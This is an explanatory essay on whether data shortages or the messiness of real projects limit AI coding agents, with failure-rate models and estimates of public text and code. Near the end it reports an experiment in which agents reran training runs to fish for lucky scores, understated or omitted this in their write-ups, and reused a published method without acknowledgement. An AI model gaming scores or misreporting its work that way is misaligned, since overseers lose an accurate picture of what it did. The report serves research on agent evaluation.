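# Does a shortage of training data or the messiness of real work limit AI in software engineering?

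## The two explanations and what would tell them apart

AI coding agents are language models connected to tools that let them read a code repository, edit files, run commands and see the results. By late 2026 they finish many software jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more, but they are still much less dependable when a job is vaguely described, hard to check or dependent on local knowledge. One explanation is a shortage of training data for such work. The other is that real projects are messy in ways that more training data would not fix.

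Suppose an engineer has two jobs to hand over. The first is to port a command-line program from one language to another, with a test suite that covers everything the program does. The second is to fix a large in-house billing system that gets some invoices wrong. Nobody knows which invoices are wrong, and the code follows conventions that its maintainers never wrote down.

Models do well on jobs like the port. *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI and the AI evaluator METR, is harder. The model must rebuild a whole program without seeing the source code, and its version must match the original's output on tests, some of which it never sees. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without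 AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

Fixing the billing fault requires context, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. In the paper's example, a maintainer fixing a bug guesses at the cause from past bugs in the same package, finds the right file because they know the code, and chooses between a quick patch and a thorough repair because they know their organisation's priorities. An agent from outside has none of this knowledge.

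On the data explanation, the port goes well because models have been trained on a vast amount of code and on tasks in many repositories with tests, while hardly anyone has recorded people working through faults like the one in the billing system. On the messiness explanation, the port goes well because the agent can run tests after every change to check whether it is getting closer, while the billing fault has no such check, and more training would not provide one.

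### How a coding model is made

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in its training data, a very large collection of writing and code. This collection contains a great deal of repetition. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that models learn about the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and codebases that use it in different settings, not from the original paper. A private billing system usually adds nothing to the collection, because companies guard their data and AI vendors win their business by promising never to train on it.

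Developers next collect demonstrations, which are examples of work done well, and train the model to imitate them. For an agent, the useful demonstration is a trajectory, a record of every action taken and every response received during one attempt at a task. It shows how someone arrived at the finished program as well as the program itself. According to Forethought, data-labelling companies such as Scale AI have moved from crowd workers to credentialed experts for this kind of material.

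Developers then train the model by reinforcement learning. They place it in a training environment, which is a runnable setting with a task, some tools and an automatic grader. For software, that usually means a repository with tests. The grader scores each of the model's attempts at the task, and the training algorithm adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well, so this stage cannot start without a grader. Both the environment and the experience the model gains in it count as data. Somebody has to build the environment at some expense (the startup Mechanize makes them out of real software systems), while the model generates the experience itself, using computing time.

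That dependence on graders shows in where AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had deliberately targeted and where a program can check answers. It warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks that a program can't check.

After training, the model's parameters stay fixed, but a user can still use more computing power while it works, for longer reasoning or several attempts. This is called inference-time compute. Nothing at this stage counts as training data, although the distinction isn't sharp. An agent that reads two hundred files of the billing system may work out a convention that was not in its training data, and Forethought regards such learning from context as far more sample efficient than training from scratch, meaning that it needs fewer examples.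 Developers can also save what a model produces when it reasons for a long time and train the next model on it, which turns computing power into data.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Not enough data" can mean three different things, and Forethought separates them.

Data quantity means more of the same material. A developer with ten thousand repository tasks of moderate difficulty makes another ten thousand like them.

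Data quality means better examples of the same skills, such as harder repository tasks, a task set with the broken tests removed, or an expert's careful fix for a memory leak instead of a clumsy one.

Data coverage means examples of skills that the existing data does not show at all. Forethought gives an example from finance, where a developer might have many finished spreadsheet models but no record of anyone building one. Similarly, the history of a public software repository records the fix but usually not the wrong guesses that came before it, which are most of the work in fixing the billing fault.

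The difference matters because adding data can fail for reasons unrelated to messiness. If the training data lacks fault-finding tasks, ten thousand more tidy repository tasks may not improve fault-finding at all. How much they help depends on how well reinforcement learning generalises from the tasks a model practised to those it did not. Forethought judges that this generalisation is still limited and that, if it stays so, automating AI research could require purpose-built data for most parts of the work.

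Whether data is scarce also depends on how efficiently the model learns. Kwa and colleagues note that new software engineers often need weeks before they contribute much. But a few weeks of reading code and sitting through reviews provides far less material than models are trained on. A model that learned as efficiently as the new hire would have enough data in the billing system itself. So the data explanation is partly a claim about today's learning algorithms, and better algorithms could ease the shortage without new data.

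### Messiness and time horizon

Messiness means the features of real work that tidy test tasks lack. Kwa and colleagues list vague or badly scoped goals, unclear feedback or success criteria, and the need to coordinate several streams of work at once. They say their own test tasks lack these features. Code scores the tasks, the environment changes only when the agent changes it, no other agents take part, and a single mistake is seldom fatal. They later rated many of the tasks on 16 properties related to messiness.

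Messiness is different from length or difficulty. A task can take eight hours and still be tidy, like speeding up a known program by a stated factor. But longer tasks tend to be messier, so a comparison of messy and tidy work has to allow for length. Messiness also depends partly on who does the work. The billing fault, for example, is less clear to a contractor than to the person who wrote the code.

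The usual measure of how far agents have come is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues had skilled people attempt a set of tasks, took the typical time of the successful attempts as each task's length, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the agents' results:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half.

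GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success. This figure measures how long tasks take a person, not how long GPT-5 can work unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length clearly separates the tasks it always solves from those it never does. The horizon is also shorter when more reliability is required. In the 2025 paper, the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%, a ratio that would reduce GPT-5's horizon to around half an hour.

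The human times also need careful interpretation, because METR's testers came to each task with little or no background, like a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real issues from their own repository to similar contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. If those few issues were typical, which is far from certain, GPT-5's horizon would correspond to roughly 8 to 30 minutes of a maintainer's time.

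Time horizons have grown a great deal since GPT-5. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The scale still leans towards tidy work because, as METR researcher David Rein told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, it is much easier to build a benchmark where code can verify the answer, and very hard to write code that verifies whether a short story is any good.

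### What it means for a limit to bind

The binding constraint is the one that would speed progress most if it were eased with the others held fixed. Easing a data shortage means supplying more, better or different training data, while easing messiness means tidying the work by writing the specification, adding the tests and documenting the conventions. Two constraints can also bind together, so that easing one achieves little unless the other is eased too.

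A data shortage and messiness are hard to tell apart. A messy job may be hard only because the model never trained on anything like it, in which case training on recordings of engineers tracking down vague faults would fix the problem. Or it may be hard because nobody can turn it into a training task that a grader can score, in which case the messiness causes the data shortage. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, points to the second reason: reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

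In a harder version of the messiness explanation, the missing fact exists nowhere the model can look. If only the head of accounts knows what a correct invoice should contain, no training run will supply that fact, though training could still teach the agent to ask. Kwa and colleagues saw the agents of their time fail at even simpler information-seeking. When told that documentation for an interface was in a local file, agents typically guessed at the interface first and opened the file only after an error.

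Computing power is a third possible explanation. Kwa and colleagues estimated that training compute for leading models grew by a factor of 10,000 or more between GPT-2, released in 2019, and their 2025 paper, and they doubted that it could grow by many more orders of magnitude within five years. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without running into a compute limit. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck claims but not a limit that takes effect later. His evidence concerns the pace of research as a whole, so it cannot explain why an agent gets lost in a billing system. But researchers can mistake the effect of more compute for the effect of more data in an experiment, because training on more data normally uses more compute.

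For these reasons, a gap in success rates alone is hard to interpret. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) that coding agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing the code that runs and serves models. Monitoring jobs might be shorter, more tolerant of mistakes or closer to what the agents had practised, and any of these could explain the gap.

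The explanations come apart only when data and setting vary separately.

| | Tidy setting | Messy setting |
|---|---|---|
| **Plentiful training data** | Both explanations predict success. Example: rebuilding a well-known open-source tool against its tests. | Data explanation: success close to that on tidy work of the same length. Messiness explanation: a large gap remains. Example: a vague bug report in a famous open-source project. |
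| **Scarce training data** | Data explanation: poor results despite good tests. Messiness explanation: good results, because the agent can check and correct its own work. Example: the same rebuild in a rarely used language. | Both explanations predict failure. Example: the billing fault. |

The port and the billing fault differ in both training data and messiness, so comparing them can't show which of the two limits AI. Gotree doesn't help either, because it resembles the port on both counts. Its code is public, and Epoch AI accepts that models have probably seen the MirrorCode programs in pre-training. Epoch doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, though, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they seemed to have memorised.

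It is harder to find tests for the other two combinations. MirrorCode comes close to testing clean tasks with scarce data, because its leaderboard sets most programs in both Go and Ada, and Ada has relatively little code to learn from. The program's required behaviour is the same in both languages. If a model did as well in Ada as in Go, that would count against the data explanation, unless its general programming skill had carried over. The natural source of messy tasks with plentiful data is the issue list of a large public project, but benchmark makers have mostly chosen tidier tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test built from projects such as Django and matplotlib, keeps only issues that are well specified and automatically checkable.

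### Three tests

One test is to train one copy of a model on new data and another on the same amount of old data, then give both the same messy tasks. Training both equally rules out extra computing power as the reason for any difference. If the new data closes most of the gap between performance on messy and tidy work, data was the limit. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret. Messiness may be the limit, or the researchers may have added more of the same kinds of data when the model needed more variety, or they may have tidied the new tasks so much for grading that the model couldn't learn from them how to handle messiness.

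Another test is to keep the same model but make the task less messy. Researchers could supply a reproducible example of the billing fault, a written list of conventions and a failing test, then measure how much more often the same agent succeeds. A large improvement would favour the messiness explanation, but not conclusively. Producing the reproducible example may have been most of the work, so supplying it gives the agent part of the answer. These additions also make the task more like the environments in which the model trained, so the data explanation predicts an improvement too.

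Kwa and colleagues ran a small version of this in reverse. They took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the name of the relevant report from the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 did better, with its success rate rising from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned an "AR report" when the document was actually called "ARA report", and o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. With the vaguer instructions, it explored the folders instead. This is a single task and an old model, but it suggests that what people find messy can differ from what makes a model fail.

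The third test is whether progress slows when useful data grows scarce relative to what training consumes. It should if a data shortage is the limit. If messiness is the limit, scores on tidy tasks should keep rising while messy work lags, whatever happens to the data supply. Steady progress wouldn't rule out a shortage, though, because developers may have found a way around it. Forethought holds that limited high-quality internet text did slow progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

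Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This alone might explain a slowdown beyond 30 minutes.

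It also matters whether a limit lowers performance or slows its growth. Kwa and colleagues worked through the arithmetic for o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching one working month, or 167 hours, takes about eight doublings, and at 218 days each that is 4.8 years. A fixed penalty for messiness might halve the horizon, which would add one doubling, or 0.6 years. A worsening data shortage might make each doubling take twice as long, which would add another 4.8 years. A steady gap between messy and tidy tasks is thus compatible with rapid progress on both, and evidence of a tightening limit has to come from a slowdown in growth.

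## Models of how each limit would work

A simple model of failure helps show whether a limit would lower an agent's performance or slow its improvement. The model treats a long job as a series of subtasks and estimates how often an agent completes all of them.

### A constant chance of failure

Suppose a job has n subtasks, the agent fails each one with probability P, and a single failure ruins the job. If the failures are independent of each other, the agent completes the job with probability

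(1 − P)^n

The agent's 50% horizon, counted in subtasks, is the n at which this probability equals one half:

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − P)

With P at 2%, the horizon is about 34 subtasks, and with P at 1% it is about 69. If each subtask takes an engineer ten minutes, those horizons are jobs of just under 6 hours and about 11½ hours. When P is small, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by P, so halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula to explain why progress can look slow on short tests. A rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% is hard to notice on short questions, yet it doubles the length of the job an agent can finish.

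In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the idea to METR's results. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. An hour-long task is then equally likely to succeed whether it consists of six ten-minute subtasks or sixty one-minute ones. Each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope, equal to its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

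Ord found that this curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. It also predicts that the horizon at 80% success should be about 0.32 times the horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had estimated horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

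### Failure rates that fall during a task

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk of failure change as a task proceeds. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of h, the chance of success on this curve is

0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the risk is constant and the formula is Ord's original one. When k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The difference is large for tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon, as the formula shows:

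| Task length | Constant risk (k = 1) | Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Lowering k shortens the horizon most at high reliability levels. An agent with a ten-hour horizon at 50% reliability would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about 9 minutes if its risk were constant, but only on tasks of up to about 30 seconds if k were 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord regards all these figures as deeply uncertain.

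The risk might fall because an agent that has understood a job rarely fails at it later. But the fall might also be an effect of averaging, a possibility Ord raised in his original paper. Suppose half of the tasks are tidy, with a 1% failure rate per subtask, and the other half are messy, with a 5% rate. The 50% horizon for the whole set is about 28 subtasks. If all tasks shared a single constant failure rate, that horizon would imply 8% success on jobs of 100 subtasks. The success rate in this example is instead 19%, because nearly all the long jobs that succeed are tidy ones. The risk appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. We would therefore expect Hamilton's result from any test suite that mixes easy and hard work, regardless of why some of the work is harder.

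The horizon remains a useful summary because k hardly changed as models improved. Nearly all the progress was in the other parameter, which stretches the whole curve towards longer tasks.

### Why agents fail on long tasks

An agent that fails at 2% of subtasks may be slipping at random, in which case it will probably succeed if it tries again, or it may lack the skill for those subtasks, in which case it will fail at them every time. Averaged over many jobs, both cases give the same curve, but only missing skills point to a shortage of training data.

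GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which suggests that random slips explain only some of its failures. If every attempt at every task had a 50% chance of success, an agent that tried each task six times would succeed all six times on only one task in 64.

Sinha and colleagues studied slips in isolation. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task is clearly specified and needs no planning or outside knowledge. Almost all the models got the first step right, but even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

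The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted in it, the worse the models did at turn 100. They attribute this to training, since a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled record with more errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. So the length of a task alone could make a model fail, even in about the tidiest setting possible. Reasoning fixed this, and developers obtain it partly through training and partly by using more computing power on each answer.

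Longer real jobs also go wrong for other reasons. One is messiness. A ten-line function is easy to specify and check, but a day's work on a program usually involves design choices that no test captures. Long jobs are also more likely to need specialist knowledge that is hard to look up, which would be a gap in data coverage. That probably matters less for METR's tasks, many of which concern machine learning or cryptography, than for software work in general. Models have probably also been trained mostly on short tasks, because these are cheaper to build and a fixed amount of computing allows more attempts at them.

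Agents also manage time and effort badly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day, ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, and answered criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings. Neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. More practice on week-long projects might fix this. It is equally possible that such practice would teach little unless someone first found a way to score it, because open-ended projects give few clear signs that an approach has failed.

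### If failures fall as training data grows

The constant-failure model becomes a model of data once P depends on training. The conjecture is a power law:

P = c / D^a

Here D is the amount of relevant training data, c is a constant, and the exponent a sets how much each increase in data helps. The intuition is that an agent trained on many similar subtasks rarely goes far wrong, while one trained on a few vaguely similar ones is likely to get stuck.

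Because the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by P, it grows in proportion to D^a. If data grows g-fold a year, the horizon's doubling time in months is

12 · ln 2 / (a · ln g)

For software, much new training data comes from models practising in training environments, so its growth depends on computing power. It might grow tenfold a year while developers move a rising share of a rising computing budget into reinforcement learning. Once that share stops rising, data can grow only as fast as the budget, perhaps fourfold a year. If spending levels off too, only better hardware is left, at perhaps 1.5-fold a year. These are round guesses, but they show how strongly the result depends on supply:

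| Growth in relevant data per year | Doubling time if a = 1 | Doubling time if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1.5-fold | 20.5 months | 41 months |

The model thus predicts that time horizons will keep growing, but more slowly as data growth slows. Its shortest doubling time matches the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026, but this is weak support because hundredfold growth in data with an exponent of 0.5 would give the same figure. Estimating the exponent from the horizon trend requires a separate measure of how fast relevant data has grown.

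The assumptions behind this arithmetic are open to doubt. Real agents can sometimes repair a failed subtask. The power law is a guess based on how other measures of machine learning behave, and the exponent of 1 is a convenient choice. If the risk of failure falls during a task, as Hamilton found, then with k at 0.6, halving the risk at every point multiplies the horizon by 3.2 instead of doubling it. "Relevant" data is also hard to define, since training on tidy repository tasks may barely help an agent trace the billing fault.

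Reasoning is a more basic problem for the model. The same trained network often does better when it has more time to think, even though D is unchanged. Perhaps extra thinking helps only with borderline subtasks, by letting the network recall and combine things it has already learned. But the model has no term for this, and reasoning has contributed a good deal to longer horizons. The effect of D is also hard to separate from that of compute, because a law based on computing power would produce much the same curve.

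### Messiness in the same terms

Messiness could act as a fixed penalty. If messy subtasks fail ten times as often as tidy ones, at 10% instead of 1%, the horizon drops from 69 subtasks to between 6 and 7. As long as that ratio stays the same, the messy horizon grows as fast as the tidy one but lags behind it by log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings.

Messiness could instead slow growth if practice on tidy tasks carried over only in part, so that the exponent was 0.5 for messy work and 1 for tidy work. Each doubling would then take twice as long, and so would the wait for any milestone.

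Suppose an agent's horizon on tidy work is 10 hours and doubles every 4 months. Under the fixed penalty, its horizon on messy work starts at 1 hour. Under slower growth, it starts at 10 hours but doubles every 8 months.

| Milestone | Tidy work | Messy work, tenfold penalty | Messy work, half the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (a working week) | 8 months | 21 months | 16 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 16 months | 30 months | 32 months |
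| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 31 months | 44 months | 61 months |

The fixed penalty adds about 13 months to the wait for any milestone. Slower growth adds less than that to the wait for a horizon of one working week, but more than twice as much to the wait for one working year. The two delays are equal when the milestone is ten times the current horizon. A large fixed penalty may therefore matter more than slow growth to someone deciding what to delegate next year, but slow growth matters more in any long forecast.

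Comparable measurements at several dates are needed to tell whether messiness imposes a fixed penalty on AI's time horizons or slows their growth. If horizons on messy tasks are a tenth of those on tidy tasks today, the gap may have been tenfold all along, or it may have grown from nothing over the past few years and still be widening. Ratings of messiness on benchmark tasks can estimate the gap at one time, but a single estimate can't distinguish these two cases.

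Messiness may also cap the horizon. Suppose 1% of subtasks in messy work depend on a fact that the agent has no way to discover, like a billing rule known only to the head of accounts. Suppose the agent also fails another 4% of subtasks for lack of training, and each round of added data cuts that failure rate tenfold. On tidy work, where only the 4% applies, two rounds raise the horizon from 17 subtasks to 173 and then to about 1,730. On messy work, they raise it from 14 to 49 and then to 66, and no amount of data will take it past 69. The gap between tidy and messy work is small at first, so a modest messiness penalty in weak agents is little evidence of what will limit strong ones.

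Missing data coverage would produce the same curve, because more data of the existing kinds would leave those failures in place. Researchers could tell the explanations apart only by supplying what is missing. For example, recordings of engineers tracing billing faults would raise the ceiling if coverage was the problem, but not if the agent lacked a fact that only the head of accounts knows.

### When human expertise runs out

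In the power law, training data is a single quantity, but the best data comes from people, and Forethought argues that this supply is limited. Its essay is about a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing much more hardware. The argument applies to software engineering because models learn it from code and environments that people created.

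Forethought describes human expertise as a reservoir that developers can draw on by filtering out bad code, paying better engineers for demonstrations, or turning an existing program into a training environment in which the model has to rebuild it. These methods all rely on quality that already exists, and the best data they can easily yield sets what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. To exceed it, an AI system would have to think at length to produce better demonstrations than any it trained on, or devise environments that teach it to write better software than any that exists.

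Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already build environments for tasks they could not do themselves. Forethought adds that data quality has been approaching the ceiling in many areas for some time, and that if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

Practice can make up for a shortage of training data only if checking a solution is easier than producing it, which is often not true of messy work. A model can practise porting programs at a level no engineer has reached, because a test will still show whether the port behaves correctly. But confirming that a billing system now gets every invoice right may take as much knowledge as repairing it. For that kind of work, the training data may run out with nothing to replace it, and the shortage and the messiness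 would then limit AI together.

New techniques create a separate data shortage. When an AI system invents a programming language or machine-learning method, there is no human writing about it to train on, so models may be worse at using it than at using what it replaced. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". It estimates that current language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes, so adding one good description to the training data would not be enough. An AI developer could have models write a large and varied set of examples, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less from text written by models than from text written by people. Companies with in-house frameworks already face a small version of this problem.

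Forethought concludes that both shortages would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating. In its example, an advance from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI would take 4 months, and the next advance, to superintelligence, would take 1 month. A data shortage might make each advance take 50% longer, or 6 months and 1.5 months, but the second would still be faster than the first.

This works only if the handicap is about the same each time. If the shortage lengthened the second advance to 6 months as well, the acceleration would disappear. Forethought expects an equal handicap because neither advance can draw on human data once AI is above the ceiling. That seems right for the loss of the reservoir but less certain for checking, which could become harder the further AI work moves beyond what people understand. Forethought also considers that progress above the ceiling could be faster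 than past trends suggest. If data quality has been getting harder to improve all the way up to the ceiling, those trends already include that difficulty.

Better sample efficiency would ease both shortages. If models learned from as few examples as people do, a short description of a new technique might be enough to teach it to them. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in each occupation could provide about 300 years of experience by recording their screens and surroundings for four months. An AI system could learn skills specific to one job by shadowing the person doing it. But Forethought says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved so far.

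Forethought argues that a learning method developed on tidy coding problems could also work on messy ones, because learning algorithms transfer between tasks much better than the networks they produce. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but a single learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control.

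The reply leaves out that AlphaZero always had something to learn from, because the rules of chess and Go give every finished game a definite result. A more efficient learner would need fewer examples of billing faults, but it would still need some, and a way to tell whether it had fixed them. Greater efficiency would not help where no record of the relevant experience exists.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance group GovAI, has a different objection. He told Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that the need for data will slow an intelligence explosion because AI needs data to master AI research in the first place. Forethought partly agrees, accepting that a lack of suitable data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. If Reed is right, we can't rely on AI to invent the sample-efficient algorithm that would end the shortage,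 because the data it needs to learn that work is also scarce.

### Whether AI can find better training methods

Epoch AI tested a small part of Forethought's argument. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a failed attempt may yield only a low score. With SDPO, the model reviews its attempt using feedback such as an error message, and training moves it towards what it would have done if it had had that feedback from the start. The model therefore learns more from each attempt, which is the kind of improvement Forethought's argument relies on.

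OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and excluded gains that the task's rules didn't allow, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had already learned. Fable 5 did worse, achieving 2% of the gain according to the full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), and its technique gave no real improvement.

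Both agents also repeated almost identical training runs, so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original result, and Owen and Bye report that models given the paper did not match it either. They conclude that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

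This result fits the paradigm tax, since the newer models had only one paper about SDPO, compared with thousands of tutorials and codebases for older methods. It also fits the messiness explanation. The task had a numerical score, which makes it tidier than most research, but the experiments were expensive and their outcomes varied by chance. The agents therefore had weak evidence about which changes helped, and Fable 5.1 may have abandoned a good method because of a few unlucky or badly configured runs. Giving agents many worked examples of SDPO would test the data explanation, while giving them cheaper and less noisy experiments would test the messiness explanation.

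Matching one published method is also too narrow a test to show how agents would do on research problems in general, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Broader tests have tended to use tidier problems. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, some lasting eight days. But all the runs were on one contest to train a small language model faster by improving its optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network during training. Prime Intellect isn't strongly convinced that methods found this way would carry over to the training of real models.

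## How much training material exists and what it costs

A shortage of training data should be visible in estimates of how much usable material exists and in the prices developers pay for more. The estimates for text and code are reasonably good, but most figures for training environments come from interviews and from companies that sell the environments.

### Public text

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public text exists and when developers would need all of it. In a 2024 revision, they started from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Their central estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

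Much of the web is not worth training on. Epoch AI judged that, after removing duplicates, a developer could use between 10% and 40% of it without hurting the model much, and that training on this portion repeatedly could be as useful as having up to five times as much data. It puts the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three.

The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a single training run would use the whole stock of training material between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028. That run would also need about 5 × 10^28 arithmetic operations, a thousand times the estimates for GPT-4.

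The original 2022 forecast was too pessimistic. According to Fortune (2024), the researchers first expected high-quality text to run out in 2026, but two years later they moved the date to between two and eight years from then, partly because developers had learned to get more out of the data they had. The revised forecast is harder to check because its median date is still more than a year away and the leading companies mostly keep the sizes of their training sets secret. The old trend would put training sets at about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 10.6 trillion, but Mellum2 is a fairly small model, so this is weak evidence that growth has slowed.

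Developers also found ways to improve models without a bigger text collection. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the early GPT-5 models on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later stages of training. Google, Anthropic and xAI, however, gained a good deal from larger pre-training runs. Villalobos and colleagues had expected that synthetic data and more efficient learning would probably overcome the shortage, and noted that synthetic data worked best where answers are easy to verify, as in programming.

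### Public code

The pool of public code is much smaller. The largest open collection is The Stack v3, which Hugging Face assembled by crawling GitHub up to August 2025. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* puts the collection's training set at about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories. The 2024 version had 550 billion tokens. Much of the increase came from existing code that the earlier version had missed, because Hugging Face crawled GitHub directly this time and fixed a bug that had thrown away too many files.

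Other counts suggest there isn't a vast amount left to find. The blog The Shape of Code (2024) roughly estimated 10 trillion tokens of source code and considered that probably too high. Software Heritage (2026), which archives public code, holds 27 billion unique source files from 421 million projects. Strict quality filters leave far less. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) crawled only repositories with at least 10 GitHub stars and got about 187 billion tokens from them. That is 4% of the Stack figure, although the two projects processed their files differently.

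Gaps in the training data probably matter more than its total size. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* takes a single snapshot of each repository, without its history, issues or pull requests (proposed changes, usually with a description of the problem). Some developers collect these separately. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes rebuilding the code as it stood before each pull request, so that the model is trained on the problem, the old code and the change together. It also reports that about 600 billion tokens of whole-repository code were more useful than separate files alone. The data still lacks the wrong guesses that developers made before each fix.

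The training material includes almost no private code. *CIDR* (2026), which introduces a collection of industrial code, points out that the datasets researchers commonly use come only from public open-source repositories. AI models wrote some of the newest public code, so later models will partly learn from the output of earlier ones.

### Reading the same data again

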